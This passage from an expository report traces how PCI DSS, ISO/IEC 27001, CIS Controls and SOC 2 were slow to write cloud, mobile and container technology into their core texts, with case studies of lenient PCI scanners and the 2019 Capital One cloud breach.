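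The validation allowed merchants to use Amazon's cloud, because their assessors could rely on Amazon's assessment for the underlying services and examine only what the merchant had built on top. A merchant that stored card numbers on S3 still had to encrypt them and manage the keys itself. Most cloud assurance now works this way, with one assessor examining the provider and many customers reusing the result.

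### PCI DSS: early guidance and a late mention

On 14 June 2011, the PCI Security Standards Council (2011) announced guidelines on virtualisation with recommendations for the cloud. The *PCI DSS Virtualization Guidelines* (2011) advised providers to identify which requirements, components and services their own compliance covered, and to state in the contract that the customer was responsible for the rest. The Council published fuller cloud guidelines in February 2013, about 15 months after participating organisations voted for the topic.

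The PCI Security Standards Council was cautious about cloud computing. Its first suggestion for simplifying an assessment was to keep card data out of the cloud. It also warned merchants against relying on a provider's claim to be "PCI compliant", because neither party's compliance makes the other compliant. Merchants had to check that the provider's assessment covered the service they used.

The core text took much longer. The standard's version history lists seven versions between October 2008 and May 2018, but the PCI Security Standards Council added cloud components to the scope only in version 4.0, in March 2022. The council had seven earlier chances to add them, so its revision schedule cannot explain the delay. It more likely thought the existing wording was enough. In 2013 it held that PCI DSS applied to any cloud environment containing card data. It also began to address shared responsibility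 without mentioning the cloud when version 3.0, in November 2013, required companies to record which requirements each service provider managed and which they managed themselves.

PCI DSS 4.0 added "cloud components" to its definition of the system components the requirements apply to, with examples such as virtual private clouds and cloud-based identity management. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022) lists this among the changes to the introductory sections, but the addition still counts as core text because the scope section determines what an assessor examines.

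The council classed the addition as "clarification or guidance", so in its view naming the cloud imposed no new requirements. It classed the replacement of "firewalls" and "routers" with "network security controls" as an "evolving requirement", its category for changes that keep the standard "up to date with emerging threats and technologies". The broader term lets a company meet the requirements with whatever a cloud provider offers in place of a firewall.

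Companies could use version 3.2.1 until 31 March 2024, two years after version 4.0 came out. Many of the new requirements remained optional until 31 March 2025. One of these required providers with many customers to test the separation between those customers every six months. The test became mandatory more than 14 years after Amazon and its assessor had settled the question between themselves in 2010.

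### ISO/IEC 27001: from suppliers to a cloud control

The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 treated a cloud provider like any other supplier. Annex A had five controls on suppliers, covering a general policy, security terms in contracts, the technology supply chain, reviews of the supplier's service and changes to that service. A careful company could use these controls to cover most cloud risks, but the controls suited a negotiated contract with a known supplier better than a service that any employee could start using with a credit card.

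ISO and IEC published two standards for the cloud. ISO/IEC 27018 (2014) covers personal data that a public cloud provider handles for its customers. ISO/IEC 27017 (2015) explains how to apply the general controls in ISO/IEC 27002 to cloud services, with advice for both providers and customers. It also adds seven controls, including ones for dividing responsibilities, separating virtual environments, and returning or deleting a customer's data when the contract ends.

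Neither standard changed what a company needed for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but certification bodies can assess a provider against them in the same audit. Auditors have done this for Amazon, according to the AWS security blog. A customer that wanted this extra evidence had to know the two standards existed and ask for it.

The ISO/IEC 27001 edition of 25 October 2022 finally added control 5.23, "Information security for use of cloud services", to Annex A. It requires processes for acquiring, using, managing and leaving cloud services, in line with the company's own security requirements. The four controls before it still deal with suppliers in general. The previous edition had five such controls, two of which were merged.

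The German certification body DQS explains what a company should work out in order to implement the control:

- what it requires of a cloud service, how it will choose one and what it will use it for;
- which safeguards the provider operates and which the company operates;
- how the company will obtain evidence that the provider's safeguards work;
- what happens after a security incident;
- how the company will monitor the service, change it or leave it.

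DQS presents much of this as compulsory, but the control itself is a single sentence, and most of the detail comes from ISO/IEC 27002, where it is advice.

Certificates under the 2013 edition lasted until 31 October 2025, just over 19 years after EC2 went on sale. Cloud use was widespread well before then. DQS cites a study in which 84% of German companies were already using cloud services in 2022. *The Importance of Properly Scoping Cloud Environments* (2021), by the PCI Security Standards Council and Cloud Security Alliance, cites a survey by the consultancy Accenture in which more than 90% of enterprises used the cloud in some form. Some of that use was probably minor, but there would almost certainly still be a lag if it were counted from the date when half of companies used the cloud.

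### CIS reorganises, SOC 2 stays the same

Version 8 of the CIS Controls brought the cloud into the text nearly 15 years after EC2 opened. Earlier versions followed the way companies divided up their equipment, with separate controls for the network boundary and for wireless access. In Version 8, CIS regrouped the safeguards by activity, such as managing accounts or protecting data, instead of by who manages the device, so a company can apply the same safeguard to a server in its basement and one it rents. The inventory control, which had covered "hardware assets", now covers "enterprise assets", including those in cloud environments.

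CIS also added a control on service providers. Its most basic safeguard, recommended to every enterprise, is to keep a list of providers. This list extends the inventory to cases where a company has no machine to list. The more demanding safeguards include putting security terms in contracts, assessing providers, and securely closing accounts and removing data when a contract ends.

The AICPA wrote the SOC 2 criteria in 2017 in terms general enough to cover a rented server. In autumn 2022 it revised the points of focus but left the criteria unchanged. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), the new points include the inventory and location of assets, and the revised ones encourage companies to consider access across all of a system's infrastructure, including service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people. Colby lists another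 on vulnerabilities from vendors and business partners. All of these are relevant to a company in the cloud, although most apply equally to one with its own servers.

The new points are optional, but EY advised companies to consider whether they needed to change their controls, and an auditor who reads the points may well ask about them. SOC 2 has no text lag for the cloud, because the criteria still didn't mention it after the 2022 revision. Auditors could already carve out a cloud provider's controls, as A-LIGN did at ANS.

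The dates for the other two frameworks are as follows, with the years since August 2006 in brackets.

| Event | PCI DSS | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud passes | November 2010 (4.3) | November 2010 (4.2) |
| First companion guidance on the cloud | June 2011 (4.8) | 2014 (about 8) |
| Cloud in the core text | March 2022 (15.6) | October 2022 (16.2) |
| New text binding on everyone | March 2024 (17.6) | October 2025 (19.2) |

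CIS, the PCI council and ISO issued their cloud guidance at widely different times, particularly as CIS took until 2019. Yet all three added cloud computing to their core texts within 17 months of one another, despite having very different procedures. They may simply have felt little urgency while companies could be assessed under the old wording.

### Schemes written for the cloud

Other bodies wrote cloud controls much sooner. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, released the first version of its Cloud Controls Matrix in 2010, less than four years after EC2 opened. Version 4, from 2021, contains 197 controls in 17 areas. The alliance maps them to other catalogues, including ISO/IEC 27001 and PCI DSS, so a provider can reuse its evidence. It also runs a public register, STAR, where providers can post a self-assessment or the result of an outside audit. In 2024 and 2025,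 Amazon's auditors covered the matrix in the same audits as the ISO standards.

The American government set up FedRAMP in December 2011 to approve cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP starts from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, selects a set according to how much harm a breach could do, and adapts it to the cloud. A document that selects and adapts parts of an existing framework is called a profile or overlay. An independent assessor tests the service, and other agencies can reuse the approval. FedRAMP has since begun moving towards more continuous checks. ISO again came later, publishing the technical report *Information technology — Cloud computing — Audit of cloud services* in March 2022. ISO technical reports contain no requirements.

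So specialists knew enough to write usable cloud controls by about 2010, which weakens the argument that the general frameworks had to wait for practice to settle. But the specialists' schemes applied only to companies that chose them or sold to the government, and they dealt mainly with cloud providers. A customer could have picked a provider with every available certificate and still left its own storage open to the internet, and its ISO/IEC 27001 audit would have used a catalogue with no cloud controls.

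### What changed for an assessed company

A software company that ran its product on a large public cloud and held a certificate under the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 had to add control 5.23 to its Statement of Applicability to move to the new edition. It also had to show its auditor a process for choosing, using and leaving cloud services. If it had applied the supplier controls well, it already had much of this process. The plan for leaving was probably the part most often missing, because a company can use a cloud service for years without considering how it would get its data back.

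The control has less effect on the provider's terms. DQS notes that customers often cannot negotiate cloud agreements. It recommends that they look for commitments on matters such as where the provider stores data, how it helps after an incident and whether it gives notice of major changes. A small customer that cannot obtain these can only choose another provider or record that it accepts the risk. The auditor can then check that the customer made a decision, but recording it does not make the service safer.

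Merchants' cloud systems had been in scope for PCI DSS for years, so the new scope wording mostly meant that merchants could no longer argue otherwise from the text. Providers had more to do under version 4.0, which requires them to answer customers' requests for information about their compliance and about which requirements each side must meet. If a provider handles a requirement for a merchant and cannot show that it meets it, the assessor must treat that requirement as not in place for the merchant either. In 2010, by contrast, Amazon had maintained in an FAQ, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Amazon and PCI DSS Level 1 Compliance*, that it did not need validation because it did not directly manage card data.

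## How the frameworks took in mobile devices and containers

Apple put the first iPhone on sale in June 2007. By then, ISO/IEC 27001 had included a control on mobile computing for more than a year and a half, so its text lag for smartphones is negative. PCI DSS, by contrast, did not name containers until nine years after the first release of Docker, the software that made them popular.

### Phones that belong to employees

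A company that issues a laptop owns both the machine and the work on it, so it can choose the settings, inspect the laptop and ask for it back when the employee leaves. Once employees began reading work email on their own phones, the company owned only some of the data on those phones.

When an employee loses a phone, the company can send a remote wipe command, which erases the phone the next time it connects to a network. The company loses little if it owns the phone, but if the employee owns it, the command may also destroy family photographs and private messages, and the company may have no right to send it unless the employee agreed beforehand.

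CIS's *New Release*, which announced a guide to mobile devices, distinguished four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Owner of the phone | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged | Usually the employee | Nothing on the phone, although the phone can reach work email, contacts and calendars |
| Bring your own device | Employee | Access to work systems, often through the email system, and the phone itself only if the employee consents |
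| Corporate-owned, personally enabled | Company | Some settings, while leaving most personal use alone |
| Fully managed | Usually the company | Nearly everything, so the employee needs a second phone for personal use |

CIS considered the unmanaged arrangement the most dangerous, though it was popular with small companies and startups. CIS advised giving employees' own phones the least access.

A common compromise is to keep work apps and data in a separate area of the phone, which the company can erase without touching the rest. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for enterprise mobility* (2026) require this separation when staff use their own phones for sensitive government data, and require agencies to prevent staff from storing classified data on those phones. Under the guidelines, agencies should also take legal advice before they allow private devices. The directorate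 numbers and dates the revisions of each control separately, and one control on private devices had reached revision 11 by June 2026.

### A control written for laptops

The 2005 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 required a formal policy and "appropriate security measures" against the risks of "mobile computing and communication facilities", as *ISO 27001 Controls and Objectives* records. The control named no devices, but the accompanying advice in ISO/IEC (2005), the standard now numbered ISO/IEC 27002, listed notebooks, palmtops, laptops, smart cards and mobile phones.

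That advice suits a company laptop. It recommends encryption, backups, virus protection and staff training, and tells users to watch for people reading over their shoulders. It also suggests special locks for equipment left in places such as cars and hotel rooms. But it doesn't discuss who owns the device or how to erase it remotely.

The drafters covered privately owned equipment under a separate control on teleworking, which mostly concerned people working from home. They warned that legislation might prevent a company from inspecting an employee's own machine, and that the company and the employee might dispute the rights to work created on it. Both problems later arose with phones. A company writing a phone policy in 2008 could have used this advice if someone had realised that guidance on home offices also applied to phones used on the move.

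The control changed little in 2013. Cloudaware's *A.6.2.1 Mobile device policy* reproduces the new wording, which requires a policy and supporting measures to manage "the risks introduced by using mobile devices". The advice in ISO/IEC 27002 changed much more, adding remote erasure and a passage on private devices, which suggested that employees sign an agreement allowing the company to wipe its data. In 2022 the drafters replaced the mobile control with a broader one on "user endpoint devices", which covers both phones and desktop computers.

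The 2005 control was general enough to last, and its advice listed mobile phones, so smartphones were covered. But for about six years that advice was still mostly about laptops. A company could add "and phones" to its laptop policy and have something to show an auditor without ever deciding whether it could wipe an employee's phone. The standard's risk assessment should have led a careful company to that question, but a careless one had no specific advice to prompt it until 2013. The negative text lag is therefore a poor measure of how well certified companies protected phones.

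Companies could also avoid the control by declaring it inapplicable. BSI's *ISO/IEC 27001 Mapping guide* notes that they can do this with Annex A controls. A company that issued no phones might have declared the control inapplicable even though its staff read work email on their own phones. An auditor should challenge that reasoning, but would first have to ask what staff did with their phones.

### CIS and PCI on phones

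CIS wrote its first mobile guide for version 6.0 of the controls, which came out in October 2015. The guide therefore came more than eight years after the first iPhone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Center for Internet Security Releases Companion Guides* reported that CIS wrote it because mobile devices were starting to replace laptops for regular business use and more organisations were letting employees use their own devices. On 7 March 2019, CIS published another guide, for version 7, which went through the controls for Android and Apple devices (CIS, 2019).

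The lag in the text is harder to measure. Versions 6 and 7 of the CIS Controls already listed mobile devices in the title of the control on secure configuration, alongside laptops, workstations and servers. But version 8, released in May 2021, almost 14 years after the iPhone, was the first to include safeguards designed around phones. One covers remote wiping and applies only to devices the enterprise owns, which avoids the dispute over erasing employees' photographs. Another calls for a separate work area on the phone.

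The PCI Security Standards Council had to address both employees' phones, which might connect to systems that hold card data, and merchants' phones, which might be used to take payments. For employees, PCI DSS had long required personal firewall software on their own computers, a rule plainly written for laptops. Version 4.0 instead requires security controls on any computing device that connects to both untrusted networks and the card data environment, according to the council's list of changes. Version 4.0's scope section also names tablets and mobile devices.

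The council wrote separate documents for taking payments on mobile devices. It issued guidelines for app developers in 2012 and for merchants in 2013. In 2018 it published Software-based PIN Entry on COTS (commercial off-the-shelf), a standard for entering PINs on an ordinary phone or tablet. It added a standard for contactless cards in 2019 and a combined one, Mobile Payments on COTS, in 2022. A shop's phone needs different protections from a payment terminal because it lacks the terminal's tamper-resistant hardware. These standards mainly bind the companies that build the payment systems. Writing a separate standard also let the council act four years before it finished version 4.0 of PCI DSS.

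### What containers and orchestration tools are

A container holds one program, or part of one, and the files it needs to run. It starts as an image, a read-only template that developers build and store in a library called a registry. Any number of identical containers can run from one image.

Containers on the same machine share its operating system, whereas each virtual server has its own. Sharing makes containers quick to start. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for Containers and Container Orchestration Tools* (2022) gives startup times of seconds for a container and, in many cases, minutes for a virtual server. Sharing also weakens the separation between containers, because an attacker who breaks out of one may be able to reach the machine underneath and the other containers on it.

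A large application can consist of hundreds of containers spread over many machines, too many to manage by hand, so an orchestration tool manages them. If staff ask for 20 copies of the checkout program, for example, the tool chooses the machines, starts the copies and replaces any that fail. The best-known tool is Kubernetes, which Google released as open-source software in 2014. The group of machines it manages is called a cluster.

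To fix a flaw in the checkout program, developers normally build and test a new image rather than repair the running containers. The tool then destroys the old containers and starts new ones. According to *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), an organisation may go from releasing a new version every quarter to releasing new components weekly or daily. Replacing containers can improve security, since the company runs exactly the software it tested. It also moves much of the responsibility for updates from the operations team to the developers.

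### Why older controls miss them

Suppose an online shop replaces all its containers every day. An older firewall rule might let the checkout program reach the customer database by allowing connections from its network address. The next day the checkout program has a different address, so the rule blocks it, and may admit another program that now has the old address. The PCI guidance lists fixed addresses among the assumptions a company must rethink. It recommends blocking traffic between containers by default and allowing only the connections that each application needs.

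Periodic scans have a similar problem. PCI DSS requires companies to scan for known vulnerabilities at least once every three months. In a 90-day quarter, the shop runs 90 successive sets of containers, and a single scan of the running systems examines only one set. The solution is to scan the images, because a flaw in an image appears in every copy, as with the templates for cloud servers. The shop can check each image before use and keep checking those in its registry as researchers discover new flaws.

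With containers, a list of servers goes out of date as quickly as it did in the cloud, and logs, the records of what a program did, are also easier to lose. A log kept inside a container disappears when the container is replaced. If someone broke in on Monday afternoon, the shop's routine replacements could destroy the evidence by Tuesday. The guidance therefore recommends sending logs to a central system and watching for new programs or altered files inside running containers, since a running container's contents should not normally change.

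### Nine years from Docker to PCI DSS

Docker first became available in March 2013. The main official documents followed in this order.

| Date | Document | Years since Docker |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | CIS Benchmark for Docker | 2.1 |
| May 2017 | CIS Benchmark for Kubernetes | 4.2 |
| September 2017 | NIST's container security guide, SP 800-190 | 4.5 |
| April 2018 | PCI cloud guidelines mention containers | 5.1 |
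| March 2022 | PCI DSS version 4.0 names containers in its scope | 9.0 |
| September 2022 | PCI guidance devoted to containers | 9.5 |

A CIS Benchmark is a list of recommended settings for one product, with instructions for checking and correcting each. It is separate from the CIS Controls and their companion guides. NIST's *CIS Docker 1.6 Benchmark v1.0.0 Checklist Revisions* (2015) dates the first one for Docker to 29 April 2015. Docker 1.6 had come out only 13 days earlier, according to eWeek's *Docker Gets Serious About Security*, and the benchmark had 84 recommendations over 119 pages. One recommendation was to restrict network traffic between containers.

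NIST finalized its *Application Container Security Guide* (2017) less than six months after the first draft. It released drafts on 10 April and in July, and announced the final version on 25 September (NIST, 2017). The guide recommends safeguards at six levels: the image, the registry, the orchestration tool, the container, the host operating system and the hardware.

PCI's cloud guidelines mentioned containers in April 2018, as Cloud Native Now's *Best Practices for PCI Compliance in a Container Environment* points out, but PCI DSS itself had nothing specific about them. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS then listed containers, images and orchestration tools as examples of the cloud components in scope. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 still does not name containers.

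Unusually, PCI published its core text about six months before the dedicated guidance. During those months, companies could read that orchestration tools were in scope but had no full official guide to securing them. This probably did little harm, because companies could keep using the previous version until March 2024, 18 months after the guidance came out. The council's working group had also been writing the guidance since 2021. As with the cloud, the council already regarded any system that handled card data as in scope, whether or not the text named it.

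The delay before 2021 is harder to defend. In *Guidance for Containers and Container Orchestration Tools*, Weisz and Bartels say that even a special interest group's optional advice needs the card networks' approval. Their slides also give the questions that made the document necessary, and the first is "What are containers?" Some merchants and assessors using PCI DSS were evidently still asking this in the ninth year after Docker's release. The software company Sysdig published its own manual, *A guide to PCI Compliance in Containers and Kubernetes* (2019), more than three years before the council released its guidance.

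### An example from the PCI table

The core of the PCI guidance is a table that pairs threats with recommended practices in 16 areas. One row covers certificates, which here are digital files that prove who a user is. The threat is that some orchestration tools cannot revoke a certificate, so a thief can keep using a stolen one. The recommended practice is to avoid logging in with certificates when using such tools, and to replace certificates as company policy requires or after a break-in.

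Kubernetes is one of the tools with this weakness, although the row names no product. Suppose an administrator logs in with a certificate valid for a year, and someone steals the laptop that holds it in the second month. If the administrator used a password instead, the company could disable the account. Kubernetes has no way to revoke a certificate, so the thief could have access for ten more months unless the company reissues every certificate in the cluster.

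Rory McCune, a security specialist who blogs as raesene, worked through what each row of the table means for Kubernetes. In *PCI Kubernetes Section5 PKI*, raesene (2022) advised organisations to avoid using certificates to log in. Kubernetes components still need certificates to recognise one another, so a company cannot get rid of them entirely. It can connect Kubernetes to an outside login system for its staff. It needs such a system anyway to meet another row, which recommends a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, because raesene notes that none of the built-in login methods supports this.

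An assessor would then ask how administrators log in, look for certificates issued to people, and check that the company can disable a lost credential. The table lists none of these steps, and the row is useful only to an assessor who already knows that Kubernetes cannot revoke certificates.

### Generic guidance and a product that is hard to assess

Practitioners' main criticism of the PCI council's container guidance is that it is too general. In Learnk8s' *PCI Container Orchestration Guidance for Kubernetes*, McCune calls it "fairly generic", which is why the series of posts exists. The council deliberately avoided naming vendors, and a general document should stay accurate for longer, but others then have to work out how to apply it to specific products. VMware, for example, wrote a long manual, *PCI Best Practices for Containers and Container Orchestration*, to apply the guidance to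 its own products.

Some recommendations also conflicted with what the software could do. The table advises companies that use Windows containers to run them with Hyper-V isolation, a stronger form of separation. Kubernetes did not support Hyper-V isolation when the guidance came out, so companies running Windows containers on Kubernetes could not follow the advice.

Kubernetes is difficult to assess even with good guidance, partly because it comes in so many forms. raesene (2022), in *Assessing Kubernetes Clusters for PCI Compliance*, counted 65 certified distributions, 51 hosted services and 23 installers. File locations and default settings differ among them. In a hosted service, the cloud provider runs the part of Kubernetes that controls the rest, and customers typically cannot inspect its configuration. An assessor may have to rely on the provider's control panel, and cannot check some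 settings directly.

Version changes also make assessment harder. A new version appears every four months and only the latest three receive support, but many companies run older ones. One insecure way of controlling a cluster was at first on by default, then off by default, and later impossible to turn on. An assessor using a guide for the wrong version could report a problem that no longer exists or miss one that does.

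Assessment firms have had similar trouble. An assessor at the audit firm Schellman writes in *Navigating PCI Compliance on Kubernetes* that the concepts in PCI DSS "don't always translate well" to containers. Another Schellman article compares drawing an audit boundary around containers in several clouds to "sweeping sand off the beach". One solution is to keep card systems in their own cluster. Microsoft prefers this for its hosted Kubernetes service, although it means more infrastructure to pay for and maintain.

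### Why the benchmarks were faster

CIS published settings for Docker about two years after Docker's release, but took more than 12 years to publish a guide to applying its controls in the cloud. Since the same organisation wrote both, the difference is probably due more to the kind of document than to how quickly CIS works.

A benchmark covers one product, often one version of it, so the drafters can test each setting and have less to argue about. The product's makers can also help. According to CIS, Docker representatives worked on the first Docker benchmark with people from VMware, Rakuten and elsewhere. *CIS Security Benchmark for Kubernetes project kick-off* (Goyal, 2017) invited volunteers on 1 February and estimated that the work would take 16 weeks. CIS (2017) dated the finished benchmark 15 May, just under 15 weeks later. It had more than 100 recommendations, even though McCune,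 who worked on it, found a typical installation hard to define (*Setting a New Standard for Kubernetes Deployments*, 2017). Anyone could join the project, but CIS did not circulate drafts outside it. When an engineer asked for a public draft, Goyal replied that emailed comments would be too hard for the authors to handle.

Mistakes are also easier to fix, since a benchmark, like a companion guide, needs no transition period. The second Docker benchmark came out in April 2016 with a new version of Docker. According to Network World's *22 new concerns added to Docker security benchmark* (2016), it added 22 rules and removed 23, partly because newer versions of Docker had dealt with the problems those rules covered. More than a quarter of the original rules had lasted only a year. Companies can also automate much of the checking, and by June 2017 volunteers had released a program that ran the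 Kubernetes tests.

The speed and precision of benchmarks come with drawbacks. A benchmark goes out of date when its product does, and some versions of Kubernetes don't have one. In a post on configuration, raesene noted that in late 2022 there were no benchmarks for containerd and CRI-O, two programs that run containers under Kubernetes. Benchmarks also don't cover whether a company has trained its staff or will notice an intrusion.

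Catalogues can use benchmarks for a technology without naming it. PCI DSS already required companies to configure their systems to accepted industry standards, and Goyal noted that organisations used CIS Benchmarks for this. An assessor could therefore compare a company's Docker settings with the 2015 benchmark almost seven years before PCI DSS mentioned containers.

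## What fills the gap before the text changes, and where it fails

Four things allow a company to pass an assessment on technology that the framework's control catalogue does not name. The wording of a control may be general enough to cover it. The framework may require the company to assess its own risks and add any controls it needs. The assessor can use judgement, and the company can rely on a supplier's certificate. Each of these can fail, and all four can miss the same ordinary risk.

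Suppose a lender moved its loan applications to a public cloud in 2016 and held a certificate under the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. One of its rented servers runs a program that filters web traffic. Someone gave the program's account permission to read all of the lender's storage folders, although it needs almost none of them. Anyone who can trick the program into misusing that permission can copy every loan application.

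### General wording

The 2013 edition required regular reviews of users' access rights, whatever the technology, so it covered rented servers too. But the text doesn't settle whether the filtering program is a "user". An assessor who thinks it is will ask for a list of all accounts and may spot the problem. One who thinks it isn't will ask for a list of staff, check that leavers have lost their access, and move on.

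Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, read three American standards line by line to find out how often the wording leaves openings like this. IRS Publication 1075 protects federal tax data, PCI DSS version 3.2 protects card data, and NERC CIP 007-6 covers the computer systems that run the power grid. At least three researchers read each standard and recorded each place where an organisation that did exactly what the text required and no more could still be insecure. Four experts who worked with the standards then judged a selection of the flaws. A "confirmed" flaw is one that an expert had seen in practice, and a "plausible" flaw is one that could occur elsewhere.

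| Standard | Controls | Flaws found | Flaws the experts judged | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Card data | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Power grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The researchers deliberately gave the experts the riskiest flaws to review, so the 36 confirmations don't mean that three-quarters of all 148 flaws are real. The grid expert, who had helped write the NERC standards, also pointed out that companion standards covered some of the gaps. Still, all four experts had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, so the imagined organisation is plausible.

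About two-thirds of the flaws came from loose wording. In 76 cases the standard left out details that a secure process needs, and in another 24 it was ambiguous. Publication 1075, for example, required a review of access policies every three years or after a "significant change", without defining "significant" or naming a reviewer. An agency could have moved its files to the cloud and decided that the change was not significant. The same standard limited people's access to tax data by "need to know" but had no equivalent rule for programs. The researchers rated that flaw, the same one the lender faces, as low risk.

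More specific wording can leave out relevant technology. PCI DSS restricted what "CGI scripts" could do, but these are only one, rather old, way of running programs on a web server, and many other kinds of program could reach card data. Stevens and colleagues recommended replacing the term with "applications", which would cover more technology but leave more for the assessor to interpret.

### The duty to assess risks

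Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company must decide which controls its risks require, then check them against Annex A for omissions. It must repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. As with Dropbox, competent staff could find the risk without a cloud entry in Annex A, in this case by asking which accounts can read the loan applications.

If the lender's staff don't understand cloud services, the comparison with Annex A is supposed to catch what they missed. But the list in the 2013 edition contained nothing about the cloud. The duty to assess risks is therefore least reliable for new technology, because that is where inexperienced companies most need a prompt and the list doesn't provide one.

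Capable organisations fill such gaps. Publication 1075 required an inventory of devices but did not require anyone to compare it with the devices on the network. New York City Cyber Command, where two of the experts worked, had a system that alerted its security team whenever a new device joined. Cyber Command also restricted the accounts that programs used. But it oversaw security for 143 departments and agencies and had eight people working only on compliance, whereas a small lender might have one person working on it part-time.

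Penalties can also discourage companies from adding controls. Stevens and colleagues found two places where PCI DSS required assessors to carry out extra checks only if the company had a particular safeguard, so a company without it had one less thing to fail. The grid expert made a similar complaint about power companies, which could be fined for violations they had discovered and reported themselves. He thought many would do the minimum when fines could reach $1 million a day.

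### The assessor's judgement

An assessor who knows the cloud could still protect the lender by asking to see the filtering program's permissions, but one who doesn't would probably not think to ask. Skill varies even when the text is specific and the test is automatic. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) found this in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* when they built an online shop with deliberate security flaws and paid or signed up for services to certify it.

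The quarterly scans that PCI DSS requires usually come from a company that the PCI council has approved. Researchers tried six scanning services, four of them approved, on a test shop with 35 flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and merchants must fix 26 of those 29 to pass. The researchers ran each scan, fixed only what the service told them to fix, and scanned again until the shop passed. Two of the approved services used the same scanning system, so they have one set of results, although one cost $2,995 a year and the other $495.

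| Scanning service | Approved by the PCI council | Flaws detected (of 29) | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services passed the shop while it still had serious flaws. Some of these are hard to find from outside, and the scanners sent tens of thousands of requests looking for them. Other failures are harder to excuse. All six noticed that anyone on the internet could connect to the shop's database, which the council's scanning guide treats as an automatic failure, but only two insisted on a fix. None noticed that the shop accepted sensitive information over an unencrypted connection.

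PCI DSS already covered these flaws, and attackers had exploited most of them for years, so none of this was due to an outdated standard. The researchers suspected that incentives contributed, since a lenient scanning vendor may keep more customers than a strict one. The council does approve and test these vendors, and it sometimes removes them from its list.

The researchers then checked 1,203 live sites that took card payments, using 17 tests that would not disrupt them. They found at least one must-fix flaw on 1,031 sites, or 86%. They assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because merchants' banks require it, but did not confirm this for each site. The 86% also depends heavily on one test, which 760 sites failed because they loaded code from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered it. The published counts imply that, without that test, between 43% and 66% of the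 sites would still have had a must-fix flaw.

Merchants with fewer than a million transactions a year generally need only the scan and a self-assessment questionnaire. The longest version for merchants has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify the answers to 31 of them.

### The supplier's certificate

The lender's cloud provider has its own certificates, and its auditors have examined its buildings, its machines and the separation between customers. The lender's auditor can reasonably accept that work. But under the usual division of duties between provider and customer, the lender sets the filtering program's permissions, so the provider's auditors had no reason to look at them. If the lender's auditor assumes the provider's certificates cover everything in the cloud, nobody checks those permissions.

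Providers' marketing can encourage this assumption. Stevens and colleagues noted that Amazon offered Publication 1075-compliant cloud services to customers who wanted a "turn-key" solution. The providers themselves may well be secure. Google Cloud, Amazon Connect and Shopify were among the 68 sites that passed every test in the scan of live sites.

### Capital One

The lender is hypothetical, but in March 2019 an outsider exploited much the same weakness to copy data on about 106 million people from Capital One, one of the first large American banks to move to the cloud. Neto, Madnick and colleagues reconstructed the attack from court records and technical reports in *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*. A misconfigured firewall passed on requests it should have blocked, which let the outsider obtain temporary credentials for an account that apparently belonged to the firewall. That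 account had access to more than 700 storage folders.

Capital One had relevant safeguards on paper. It encrypted data as standard, but the credentials also allowed the intruder to decrypt it. Its logs recorded the intruder's commands, but nobody at the bank acted on them until a stranger emailed in July, almost four months later. According to press reports that Neto and colleagues cite, the bank had bought intrusion-detection software in late 2017 and had not finished installing it more than a year later.

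In an Amazon case study from 2018, a Capital One executive said that the bank had built a risk framework for the cloud before moving "a single workload". On 6 August 2020 its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2020), announced an $80 million penalty, citing the bank's failure to set up effective risk assessment before the move and to correct the problems promptly. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) dates the failure to around 2015. It adds that internal audit missed numerous weaknesses in the cloud systems and did not report others effectively, and that the board did not hold management to account for some of the concerns internal audit did raise. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings. The OCC later released it from a consent order over the breach, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

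Neto and colleagues compared the attack with version 1.1 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes that is voluntary for private companies. They concluded that the framework's recommendations "probably would have been sufficient" if the bank had applied them properly. At each stage of the attack they identified outcomes that could have helped to prevent it, 20 different ones in all. None of the 20 mentions the cloud, but one calls for managing the credentials of "devices, users and processes", which plainly includes a firewall's account, and another calls for giving accounts no more access than they need.

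That conclusion is easier to reach after a breach than before one. An outcome as broad as monitoring for unauthorised connections would fit almost any attack. The researchers also had to infer the bank's controls from public documents, including job advertisements. The OCC's findings also point to poor execution, and they are stronger evidence because the OCC supervised the bank.

If the 2015 catalogues had included a cloud control, the bank might have asked better questions before it moved to the cloud. CIS published its cloud guide only five weeks before the attack. But the cloud control that ISO later added does not specifically address program permissions, and better wording would not have made the board act on warnings it had already received. Most of the blame therefore belongs to the bank's execution, and perhaps a small share to the missing text.

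### Reports that may not reflect an audit

The assessors discussed so far in this section at least carried out assessments. In March 2026, the anonymous group DeepDelver published *Delve*, which accused the compliance-software startup Delve of inventing evidence, including records of board meetings that never happened. The group also alleged that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions and that audit firms simply signed them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the accusations cover both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001.

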